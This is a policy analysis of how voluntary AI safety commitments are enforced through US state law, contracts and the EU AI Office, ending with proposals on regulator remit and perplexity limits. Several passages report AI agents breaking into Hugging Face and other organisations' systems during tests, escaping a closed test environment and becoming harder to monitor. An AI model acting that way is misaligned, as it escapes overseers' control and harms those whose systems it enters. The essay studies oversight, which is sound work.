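Federal law could override both statutes. Shortly before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, Trump issued an executive order that authorised federal lawsuits against states over AI laws. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Cooley advised continuing to comply unless Congress or the courts intervened. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

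If Congress overrode the state laws, the effect would depend mostly on what replaced them. OpenAI has proposed writing the Californian and New York laws, along with a similar one from Illinois, into federal law before blocking the states from regulating separately, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under that proposal, developers would still have to follow their frameworks. An override without a replacement would leave Americans with little beyond the general laws on deception.

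### Supervision by contract

A developer can also make a promise binding by putting it in a contract. A public pledge is rarely a contract by itself, because courts usually look for an exchange in which each side gives something for the other's promise.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose contracts that would place independent supervisors inside each developer, with the same access as employees. All the companies would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisors directly. The supervisors would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board and finally to an independent outside body, with a deadline at each step. They could stop the company from:

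- starting a training run above an agreed size;
- releasing a model above an agreed level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment.

Anthropic has promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had said who outside the company has the power to stop anything. A contract could grant that power without new legislation. It could also set a payment for each missed test, although American courts refuse to enforce sums meant to punish rather than compensate. The power to delay a release would probably matter more to the company than such payments.

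The four authors acknowledge that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. They want the contract to set consequences for leaving, and investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to deal only with supervised developers. The power to stop training or releases would take effect only once enough companies had signed, so that the first to sign would not be held back alone. The authors accept that lasting oversight needs a statute. Three of them also work on tools for reviewing such decisions, which gives them a stake in the idea.

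Their best precedent is the New York clearing house, which examined its member banks before the United States had a central bank and could suspend or expel them. Expulsion was a serious threat because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with each other. AI developers don't depend on their rivals this way, but nearly all of them need large amounts of computing power. A condition in their cloud contracts might therefore be the closest equivalent to the threat of expulsion, except for developers that own their data centres. An agreement among rivals to stop training would also raise the competition problems that affect an industry-run regulator.

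### The two promises compared

The vague promise fares badly almost everywhere, while the measurable one gives a court or regulator something to check.

| Route | "We have appropriate safeguards" | "We rate each new model for four kinds of risk" |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Weak, unless other claims make its meaning clear | Deceptive if the company told consumers this and did not do it; usually an order before any fine |
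| EU directive, Article 6(2)(b) | Too aspirational | Covered if the promise is in a code that the company tells consumers it follows |
| Securities law | Usually treated as an aspiration | A basis for liability if false and important to investors |
| SB 53 | Hard to breach, though it could be a misleading statement | A breach if it is in the framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million |
| Contract | Depends on who decides what is appropriate | A breach, with whatever lawful remedy the parties agreed |

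Bonta's suit against OpenAI shows how a vague promise can still matter. His complaint refers to "appropriate safeguards", but ties the phrase to more specific assurances about robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to contain the models. A court can compare those assurances with what happened in July. A contract could also make "appropriate" easier to judge by naming an expert whose view of it both sides must accept.

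A developer could keep the measurable promise without doing good work, for example by giving every model the lowest rating after an afternoon's testing. To be useful for safety, the promise would also have to specify the tests, the time allowed for them and what the developer must do when a model receives the highest rating.

### Would companies promise less?

If precise promises create liability, a company's lawyers will prefer vague ones. The Hewlett-Packard ruling gives them a reason to, and SB 53 allows it. As Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A developer that completes nineteen of the twenty tests it promised has broken the law, but one that promised to test "where appropriate" may have complied after completing five. A developer can also weaken its framework after publishing it, as long as it posts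 the new version and a justification within 30 days.

OpenAI's conduct doesn't settle whether this happens in practice. The new framework it published after SB 53 took effect added a category for loss of control, so at least on paper it promised more. But OpenAI had not yet paid a penalty for a broken promise, and a fine over the missing ratings might change how it writes the next version.

A legislature can limit the problem by specifying what every framework must contain. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) presents compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53 already requires a large developer to cover all ten topics, but it mostly asks for a description of the company's approach, which can lack detail. On outside testing, for example, a developer could perhaps write that it uses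 external experts when it considers them useful.

A minimum standard therefore has to be specific enough for a company to breach. New York's office could use its rule-making power to require each developer to state in its framework which tests it will run, when it will run them and who can delay a release. The EU has gone further by combining legal duties with a detailed code.

Some developers would then promise only the minimum, and the public would lose any extra commitments they might otherwise have kept. That loss is real but probably modest, since the record of the White House commitments suggests that companies often fall short of promises nobody enforces. Governments and customers can also better predict how a company will behave from a shorter promise that it expects to keep.

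## How does the European AI Office enforce a code that companies may decline to sign?

A company that declines to sign the EU's code of practice still has to meet its duties under the EU AI Act, which the European AI Office enforces. It isn't bound by the code's detailed commitments, but it has to show the Office by other means that it complies with the Act.

### What a signature is worth in law

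Article 53 of the Act requires every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware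 it runs on. Article 55 does not specify how long the tests should last, who should run them or what result is good enough, but the code supplies much of that detail.

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the EU AI Act allow a developer to "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that meets the standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which obliges the regulator to assume that it complies until the regulator can show otherwise. Commentators disagree about whether signing a code has the same effect, but both articles and Recital 117 attach the presumption only to the standard.

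Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, which is weaker than a legal presumption that it complies. The AI Office could accept that a signatory had kept every commitment in the code and still find that it had failed to reduce a systemic risk. This is unlikely in practice, because the Commission would struggle to justify fining a company for following a code it had declared adequate. The Commission and the board of member states made that declaration in August 2025, and the Commission has said in its guidelines for developers that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code.

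A company demonstrates compliance by carrying out the code's commitments, not just by signing it. The Commission gave companies some time to do this. According to guidance carried by EUbusiness, the AI Office was to work closely with developers in the first year, "in particular" those that adhered to the code.

### What the safety chapter requires

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments.

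A signatory must write a safety framework, give the AI Office an unredacted copy and review it at least once a year. For each model it has to examine at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

A signatory defines levels of risk in advance, decides which are acceptable, and leaves a safety margin in case its tests underestimate what the model can do. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. By the time it releases the model, it normally has to send the AI Office a "Model Report" with its test results and its reasons for considering the release safe.

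Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model. A signatory can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the signatory looked early for suitable evaluators and found none.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm, such as damage to health or property.

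These commitments are much firmer than those in the Seoul text, which let each company decide what risks its framework would cover and gave no authority the right to read the full framework. But each signatory still decides how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could follow the code faithfully and reach different decisions about the same model.

### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed all three chapters. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and documentation. It complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far.

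Meta did not sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The list of signatories that the Commission published the following month included no Chinese developers.

The European Commission states that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models have signed. This is a better measure of coverage than the number of signatories, because many signatories are small companies with no model in the systemic-risk group, so the safety chapter has no practical effect on them yet.

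### The powers that took effect on 2 August 2026

The AI Office prefers to talk with a developer first and keeps its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not sufficient. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a developer's practices with the company, as the first tool of choice. It has held them since August 2025 and said that it would, if anything, intensify them after gaining its new powers.

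Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must explain the purpose of the request and set a deadline. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company ignores the request, the Commission can issue another one, and the company then risks a fine for failing to reply. False, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine.

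**Evaluation of the model (Article 92).** If the documents are insufficient, or if the AI Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for access to the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and can require a way to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. This access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees.

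The regulation also lets the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging that would track the evaluation. A company could use the logged questions to learn what the AI Office was looking for and train its next model to give the expected answers.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw or recall it. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments then, the Commission can make them binding by decision and close the matter. A voluntary offer can thus become a legal obligation, much as Canadian banks can be fined for breaking a compliance agreement.

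Article 93 also makes the AI Office's technical capacity important. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Act doesn't set this condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, but the Commission must still show that either step is necessary and appropriate, which would be hard without test results.

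Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The 3% limit is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can impose the same fine on a developer that refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a corrective measure.

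Before fining a developer, the Commission must open proceedings, send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The developer may see the documents the findings rely on. It can also challenge the final decision in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under Article 10 of the regulation, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

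The Commission's regulation allows it to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

In July 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's other duties, those for "high-risk" systems such as the ones used in recruitment. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay doesn't directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

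### The first four months

When enforcement began, the AI Office offered three ways for people outside the Commission to report a breach. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a complaint tool for the public, a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI developers, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. Two of the three require people to give their names, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

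The public complaint tool covers AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) that the AI Office supervises. Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 have a separate channel, which is for companies that build on a model (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). A campaign group that suspects a developer of skipping its safety tests therefore appears to have no dedicated channel, although it can still write to the AI Office. Employees, who are more likely to know about a skipped test, can use the whistleblower tool.

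The Commission also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. He supports the Office's model testing. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Office to systemic risks, and such an alert can be grounds for evaluating a model.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Most of the requests seem to have been about copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that these went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

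A smaller group, developers of the most advanced models, had to answer safety questions about how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Some leading developers received no request because the AI Office had already been in close contact with them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, thought the document, titled "Simple request for information", was less simple than its title suggested. He had considered the approach "very cooperative" until then, and took the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expected developers to have their documents ready.

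In the summer, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Officials quoted in Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said that both companies had informed the Commission before the public knew. According to a Euronews report recounted in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Although both companies had signed the code and were cooperating, the AI Office still needed a legal power to pursue the answers it wanted.

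The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss the incidents and the monitoring problem (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

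In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has therefore used only the first of its formal powers against them so far.

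Any proceedings would have to address the difficult legal question of whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a developer places the model on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October, and several lawyers think the exclusion covers such testing. However, Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", and people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

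The text supports both readings. The exclusion clearly covers an ordinary experiment on an unreleased model. It is harder to apply to a company that already sells models in the EU, has promised in the code to manage risks throughout a model's life, and lets an experiment reach other people's computers. But if the lawyers are right, the AI Office may have no power over some of the most serious AI incidents to date, even though the companies signed the code.

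### The same failure by a signatory and a non-signatory

Suppose two developers, only one of which has signed the code, each release a model with systemic risk in the EU. Neither asked outside evaluators to test how well its model could carry out cyber-attacks, because each wanted to launch before a competitor. An employee at each company reports the omission through the whistleblower tool.

The AI Office starts with more information about the signatory than about a company that didn't sign, because it has the signatory's framework and Model Report. The report should either describe the outside tests or explain why there were none. The Office can ask the company whether one of the exceptions applied. Wanting to launch first isn't an exception, so a company that skipped the tests for that reason has broken the code.

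A company that declines to sign the code has not promised to use outside evaluators. Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention them, and a recital refers to "internal or independent external testing" only "as appropriate". The company can therefore argue that its own staff tested the model well enough, but it has to demonstrate this. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it should compare its methods with the code and explain the differences. They also warn that companies that have not signed may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they do.

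A signatory that skips the outside testing it agreed to has breached the code, but that doesn't automatically lead to a fine, because Article 101 penalises breaches of the AI Act itself. The signatory can still argue that its internal tests satisfied Article 55. It would then be in nearly the same position as a company that hadn't signed, except that it would have to explain why it skipped the outside testing.

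| Stage | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI Office already has | The full framework and a Model Report | The notification that the model exists, and whatever the company has supplied |
| First question | Did you keep the commitment, or did an exception apply? | How do your own methods satisfy Article 55? |
| Effect of having no outside evaluation | A breach of the code, and evidence of a breach of the Act | Evidence of a breach only if the company's own testing was inadequate |
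| Evaluation and corrective measures | Same powers | Same powers |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Same |
| Setting the fine | The Commission must take commitments under the code into account | No such commitments to consider |

The last row might favour the signatory, because the Commission's guidelines treat commitments under the code as a possible mitigating factor. However, a company is unlikely to get much credit for a commitment it has just broken.

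A company that refuses to sign the code is still supervised, but it has more room to argue about what the law requires. Its refusal also makes more work for the AI Office, which has to assess methods that no other company uses. That extra work is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping the code voluntary, as long as few companies refuse. If most developers withdrew, the AI Office would need many more technical staff to do the same job.

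### Is the AI Office too slow or too small?

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published days before the new powers took effect, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Virkkunen had given a slightly higher figure when a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules. She said that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The two figures may come from different dates or ways of counting.

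Pour Demain, a think tank, considers the planned staff and budget inadequate. It recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. That would be about four times as many people as the safety unit has now, although the comparison is rough because other parts of the AI Office also do some of this work.

Forty people may be enough to read a few leading developers' reports, but they would find it much harder to evaluate several models at once while also pursuing two contested cases and checking the methods of companies outside the code. Developers release new models every few months, so an evaluation that takes half a year could describe a model that customers no longer use.

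The Commission can add to its capacity by drawing on the Scientific Panel, and the EU's cybersecurity agency supports its work on cybersecurity. It can also hire outside experts to evaluate a model, but under its regulation it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection against conflicts of interest, though it may rule out some of the most experienced evaluators, since developers are their main customers.

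Critics also want the AI Office to move faster and use more of its powers. In November, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA wrote to EU leaders, backed by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they asked the Commission to follow its information requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

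The Commission says it will try dialogue first and use formal powers where dialogue fails. This is reasonable, because developers probably share more with a regulator that is not about to fine them, and the AI Office needs their explanations to understand new models. The Commission must also expect a court challenge to its first decision. If it lost because it had rushed the investigation or misread the research exclusion, every later case would be harder.

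OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July, and by early December the Commission had not decided whether to open proceedings. Any proceedings might take another two years, judging by the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time, so the AI Office's power to order interim measures may matter more for safety than its power to fine. The Commission would need good evidence to order such measures at short notice, which again depends on having enough people who can test a model quickly.

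## Which developers, activities and promises should the regulator's remit cover?

The European investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the EU's rules cover incidents that happened during tests. Whoever drafts the remit of a new regulator for voluntary codes can specify in advance whether it covers such incidents. They also have to decide which companies and risks the regulator oversees, and how precise a promise must be before anyone can enforce it.

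### Which developers

The narrowest remit covers only developers that sign the code. Each of them has then agreed to be supervised, and developers may accept stricter promises if the promises are optional. But a developer can avoid the regulator by not signing, and careless developers have the most reason to do so.

The alternative is to cover every developer above a threshold, usually set by training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model), revenue or capability. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a definition that is too broad would burden relatively benign models, while one that is too narrow would leave out dangerous ones.

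Two hypothetical examples show how each test can go wrong. In the first, a start-up with twenty staff and no customers downloads an open-weight model and trains it further until it is very good at breaking into computers. In the second, a large company that has signed the code trains an enormous model that can only translate between languages.

| Test | The start-up's hacking model | The large company's translation model |
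|---|---|---|
| Signature | Missed | Caught, unless the code exempts it |
| Training compute | Missed, if only the start-up's own training counts | Caught |
| Revenue | Missed | Caught |
| Capability | Caught, but only if somebody tests it for hacking | Caught if the test measures skill with language; otherwise exempt |

An advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. These models include some that advanced the frontier.

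California's law covers any developer that has trained at least one model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so Anthropic probably remains covered. But developers must publish risk assessments at release only for models above that threshold, which could exclude some of Anthropic's best models. The state also counts later rounds of training, so its total for a model may be higher than McCandlish's.

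The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommends covering only well-resourced developers at first, because they can best afford to comply. Annual spending on computing would be a better measure of a developer's resources than revenue. Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, and a revenue threshold would spare small firms, but it would also exempt a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing on sale.

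A model's capability is the criterion closest to what the regulator cares about. But someone has to test the model to learn whether the rules apply to it, and the developer would benefit if the model looked weak.

A regulator could combine the tests, using spending on computing to decide which developers must notify it of new models, and capability to decide which of those models need the strictest safeguards. Signatories would take on the code's further promises. The start-up would still escape unless the regulator could also call in a model on evidence of danger. The Tony Blair Institute would leave thresholds to expert bodies rather than put them in the Act, and McCandlish's figures are a good argument for that. Enforcement against developers based abroad is a separate problem.

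### From training to release

A remit limited to public release would miss some harms, because a model can do harm before its developer releases it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and a thief can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. Such a remit still has practical advantages. Anyone can see the date of a release, release exposes the most people to the model, and a regulator that waits for it doesn't interfere with research.

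Developers also have strong models that they have not released. 机器之心 describes three internal Anthropic models dating from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A regulator whose remit covered only released models would have no authority over how Anthropic's staff use the November model.

OpenAI's conduct supports extending the regulator's remit to training and testing before release. In September, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the company says this came "at a real competitive cost". If training can be dangerous enough to stop, a code that applies only from release starts too late. The competitive disadvantage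 also explains why a developer might not stop next time unless its rivals had to do the same.

The most contested activity is AI-assisted AI research, in which developers use existing models to design, train and test the next ones. The worry is that each generation speeds up work on its successor until people can no longer follow what is happening. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

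In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the proposal would let federal officials see more of this work while Jay Clayton's task force decides how the government should deal with developers.

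Asking developers to disclose how far they have automated their research is a modest demand, and probably the right one to start with. Nobody has established how much automation is too much, so a regulator that set a limit now would be guessing. Regular figures would at least let it notice a sudden change. It might ask how much faster AI has made a company's research and which decisions still need a person's approval. Developers would object that the answers reveal trade secrets, which is a reason to let them report in confidence. They might also measure the speed-up in different ways, so the regulator would have to specify the method.

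A regulator could cover all these activities but treat them differently. It could ask developers for notice of a large training run, tests for dangerous capabilities before staff use a model widely, and the full set of safeguards before release. Ordinary experiments on small models could stay outside its remit.

### Which risks

Most proposals for frontier AI concentrate on a few severe risks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have government agencies and national laboratories write a hazard scale for weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The idea comes from the categories used for nuclear facilities and the safety levels used for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level would require its own safeguards. The EU code covers these three risks and harmful manipulation.

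These risks come from what the model can do, whoever is using it, and few existing regulators have the expertise to assess them. Other harms depend more on how a business uses the model. If a hospital's AI tool misreads scans, the medical device regulator is better placed to respond because it knows more about scans than a code regulator would. The Tony Blair Institute would likewise leave privacy, copyright and discrimination to the bodies that already deal with them, and would give those bodies more money and staff.

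The British government accepted in 2021 that leaving the rest to sector regulators has drawbacks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) lists inconsistent or contradictory approaches in different sectors, and overlapping mandates that burden companies unnecessarily. Sector regulators also leave gaps. The Tony Blair Institute points out that educational technology has no regulator in Britain, and that misinformation cuts across many sectors.

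A code regulator could not fill every regulatory gap without losing its focus, but it could be required to share what it learns with other regulators. For example, if its testers found a model giving dangerous medical advice, it would have to tell the health regulator.

The remit's definition of severe risk should also cover failures that could plausibly have led to severe harm, not only those that did. The Hugging Face break-in fell outside California's duty to report incidents because it did not meet the state's thresholds for deaths and property damage.

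### Who controls the text

If the regulator can only approve or reject a draft code as a whole, developers remain responsible for the wording, but one weak clause can delay the rest of the code. A power to amend the draft would let the regulator fix that clause quickly, but companies that had signed the original text would then be bound by one they had not agreed to.

A workable compromise is to let the regulator propose an amendment, explain why, and give signatories, say, sixty days to accept it or leave the code. If the code remained inadequate, the regulator could replace it with a binding rule, as Australia's eSafety Commissioner can.

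The EU allows up to two years between reviews of its code, which is a long time for a list of tests to go unchanged. But constant revision also causes problems, because companies need time to put each version into practice and every redraft is another chance to lobby for weaker terms. The regulator could keep the main commitments fixed for two years and update a technical annex every six months, with an extra review after a serious incident.

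### Principles and detailed rules

A code can set principles, which state a goal and leave the method to the company, or rules, which specify the method. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a principle. A rule would require developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities according to a particular protocol.

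Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that isn't sure which conduct would be safest, but they are more expensive to enforce because someone has to judge each case. Schuett and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum and apply their framework to nine safety practices, including model evaluations and the security of model weights, because the right level of detail can differ between practices.

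Schuett and colleagues advise starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and urgently building up the regulator's capacity. They think the requirements should probably become more rule-based over time. Their advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and change rapidly, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging a company's methods than at writing detailed rules. They accept that more rules might be preferable if those assumptions are wrong.

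The plan Schuett and colleagues propose is weakest during the transition. They recommend principles partly because regulators lack expertise and information, yet enforcing a principle takes experts. Until the regulator has enough of them, a developer can satisfy "safe and secure" with a well-written document. Schuett and colleagues see this danger and want close oversight from the start, because they also assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. Their plan works only if that oversight is in place when the principles take effect.

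Ritchie and colleagues apply similar thinking to Britain, proposing a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development in place of the government's reliance on existing regulators that govern AI where it is used. Their proposal is not independent support for the theory, because Markus Anderljung co-wrote both works and both come largely from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Tony Blair Institute's paper, which drew on industry, academics and civil society, also favours principles that build on the existing voluntary commitments, but adds that some of those commitments would be hard to turn into legal requirements.

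A code can immediately set rules for procedure, such as dates, records, notices and named decision-makers, because these will not become obsolete when a new kind of model appears. The requirement that safeguards be strong enough has to remain a principle until researchers agree on how to measure their strength.

### Can a number make a promise checkable?

A numerical limit seems easier to enforce than a principle, and OpenAI's leaders suggested one in November 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

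Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage and records the probability *p* that it gave to each token, or piece of a word, that actually came next. For a passage of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. The part in brackets is the model's average "loss". Developers normally measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns from a huge collection of text.

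Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree not to go below a given perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but raised three objections, which 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) sets out.

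His first is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

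Kaplan also thinks a developer could game the measure very easily, by changing its training so that the number gets worse while the model doesn't. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a very capable model assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. A single Z in the test passage would then make the model's perplexity infinite, so it would satisfy any limit.

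An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler changes, such as an unusual way of dividing text into tokens, might be impossible to tell from honest research. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities emerge.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

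Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved at about half the speed of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If leading companies' private models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could save up unused discoveries and then advance quickly when the limit loosened.

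Even so, they support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and expect the standard to improve as people find its loopholes. Perplexity may also be a better basis for a threshold than compute. A commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

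Kaplan would track loss together with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Gaming would be harder because a developer would have to distort several measures at once. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also gives monitoring and the automation of research at least as much weight as the usual measures of performance. A developer therefore shouldn't both take the measurement and benefit from the result. The regulator or an outside evaluator would have to choose the test passages, keep them secret and run the test.

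### Rewriting a vague commitment

In the Seoul commitments, developers promised to assess the risks of their models across the whole lifecycle, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. An inspector could hardly find a company in breach of this promise, because it doesn't specify which risks to assess, what counts as an assessment, or when any test must happen except the one before release.

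A version that an inspector could test might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. We will test every model above the notification threshold for its ability to carry out cyber-attacks, help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and evade human control.
2. We will finish these tests before anyone outside the development and testing teams uses the model, and repeat them on the final version before public release.
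3. We will follow a test plan that we filed with the regulator at least 30 days earlier. The plan will state the tests, the minimum time for each and the results at which we will stop.
4. If a model reaches one of those results, we will not give it to more people until an outside evaluator confirms in writing that the safeguards in the plan work.
5. We will not skip or shorten a test unless the regulator agrees in writing beforehand.
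6. We will keep dated test logs and a copy of each version we tested for five years.
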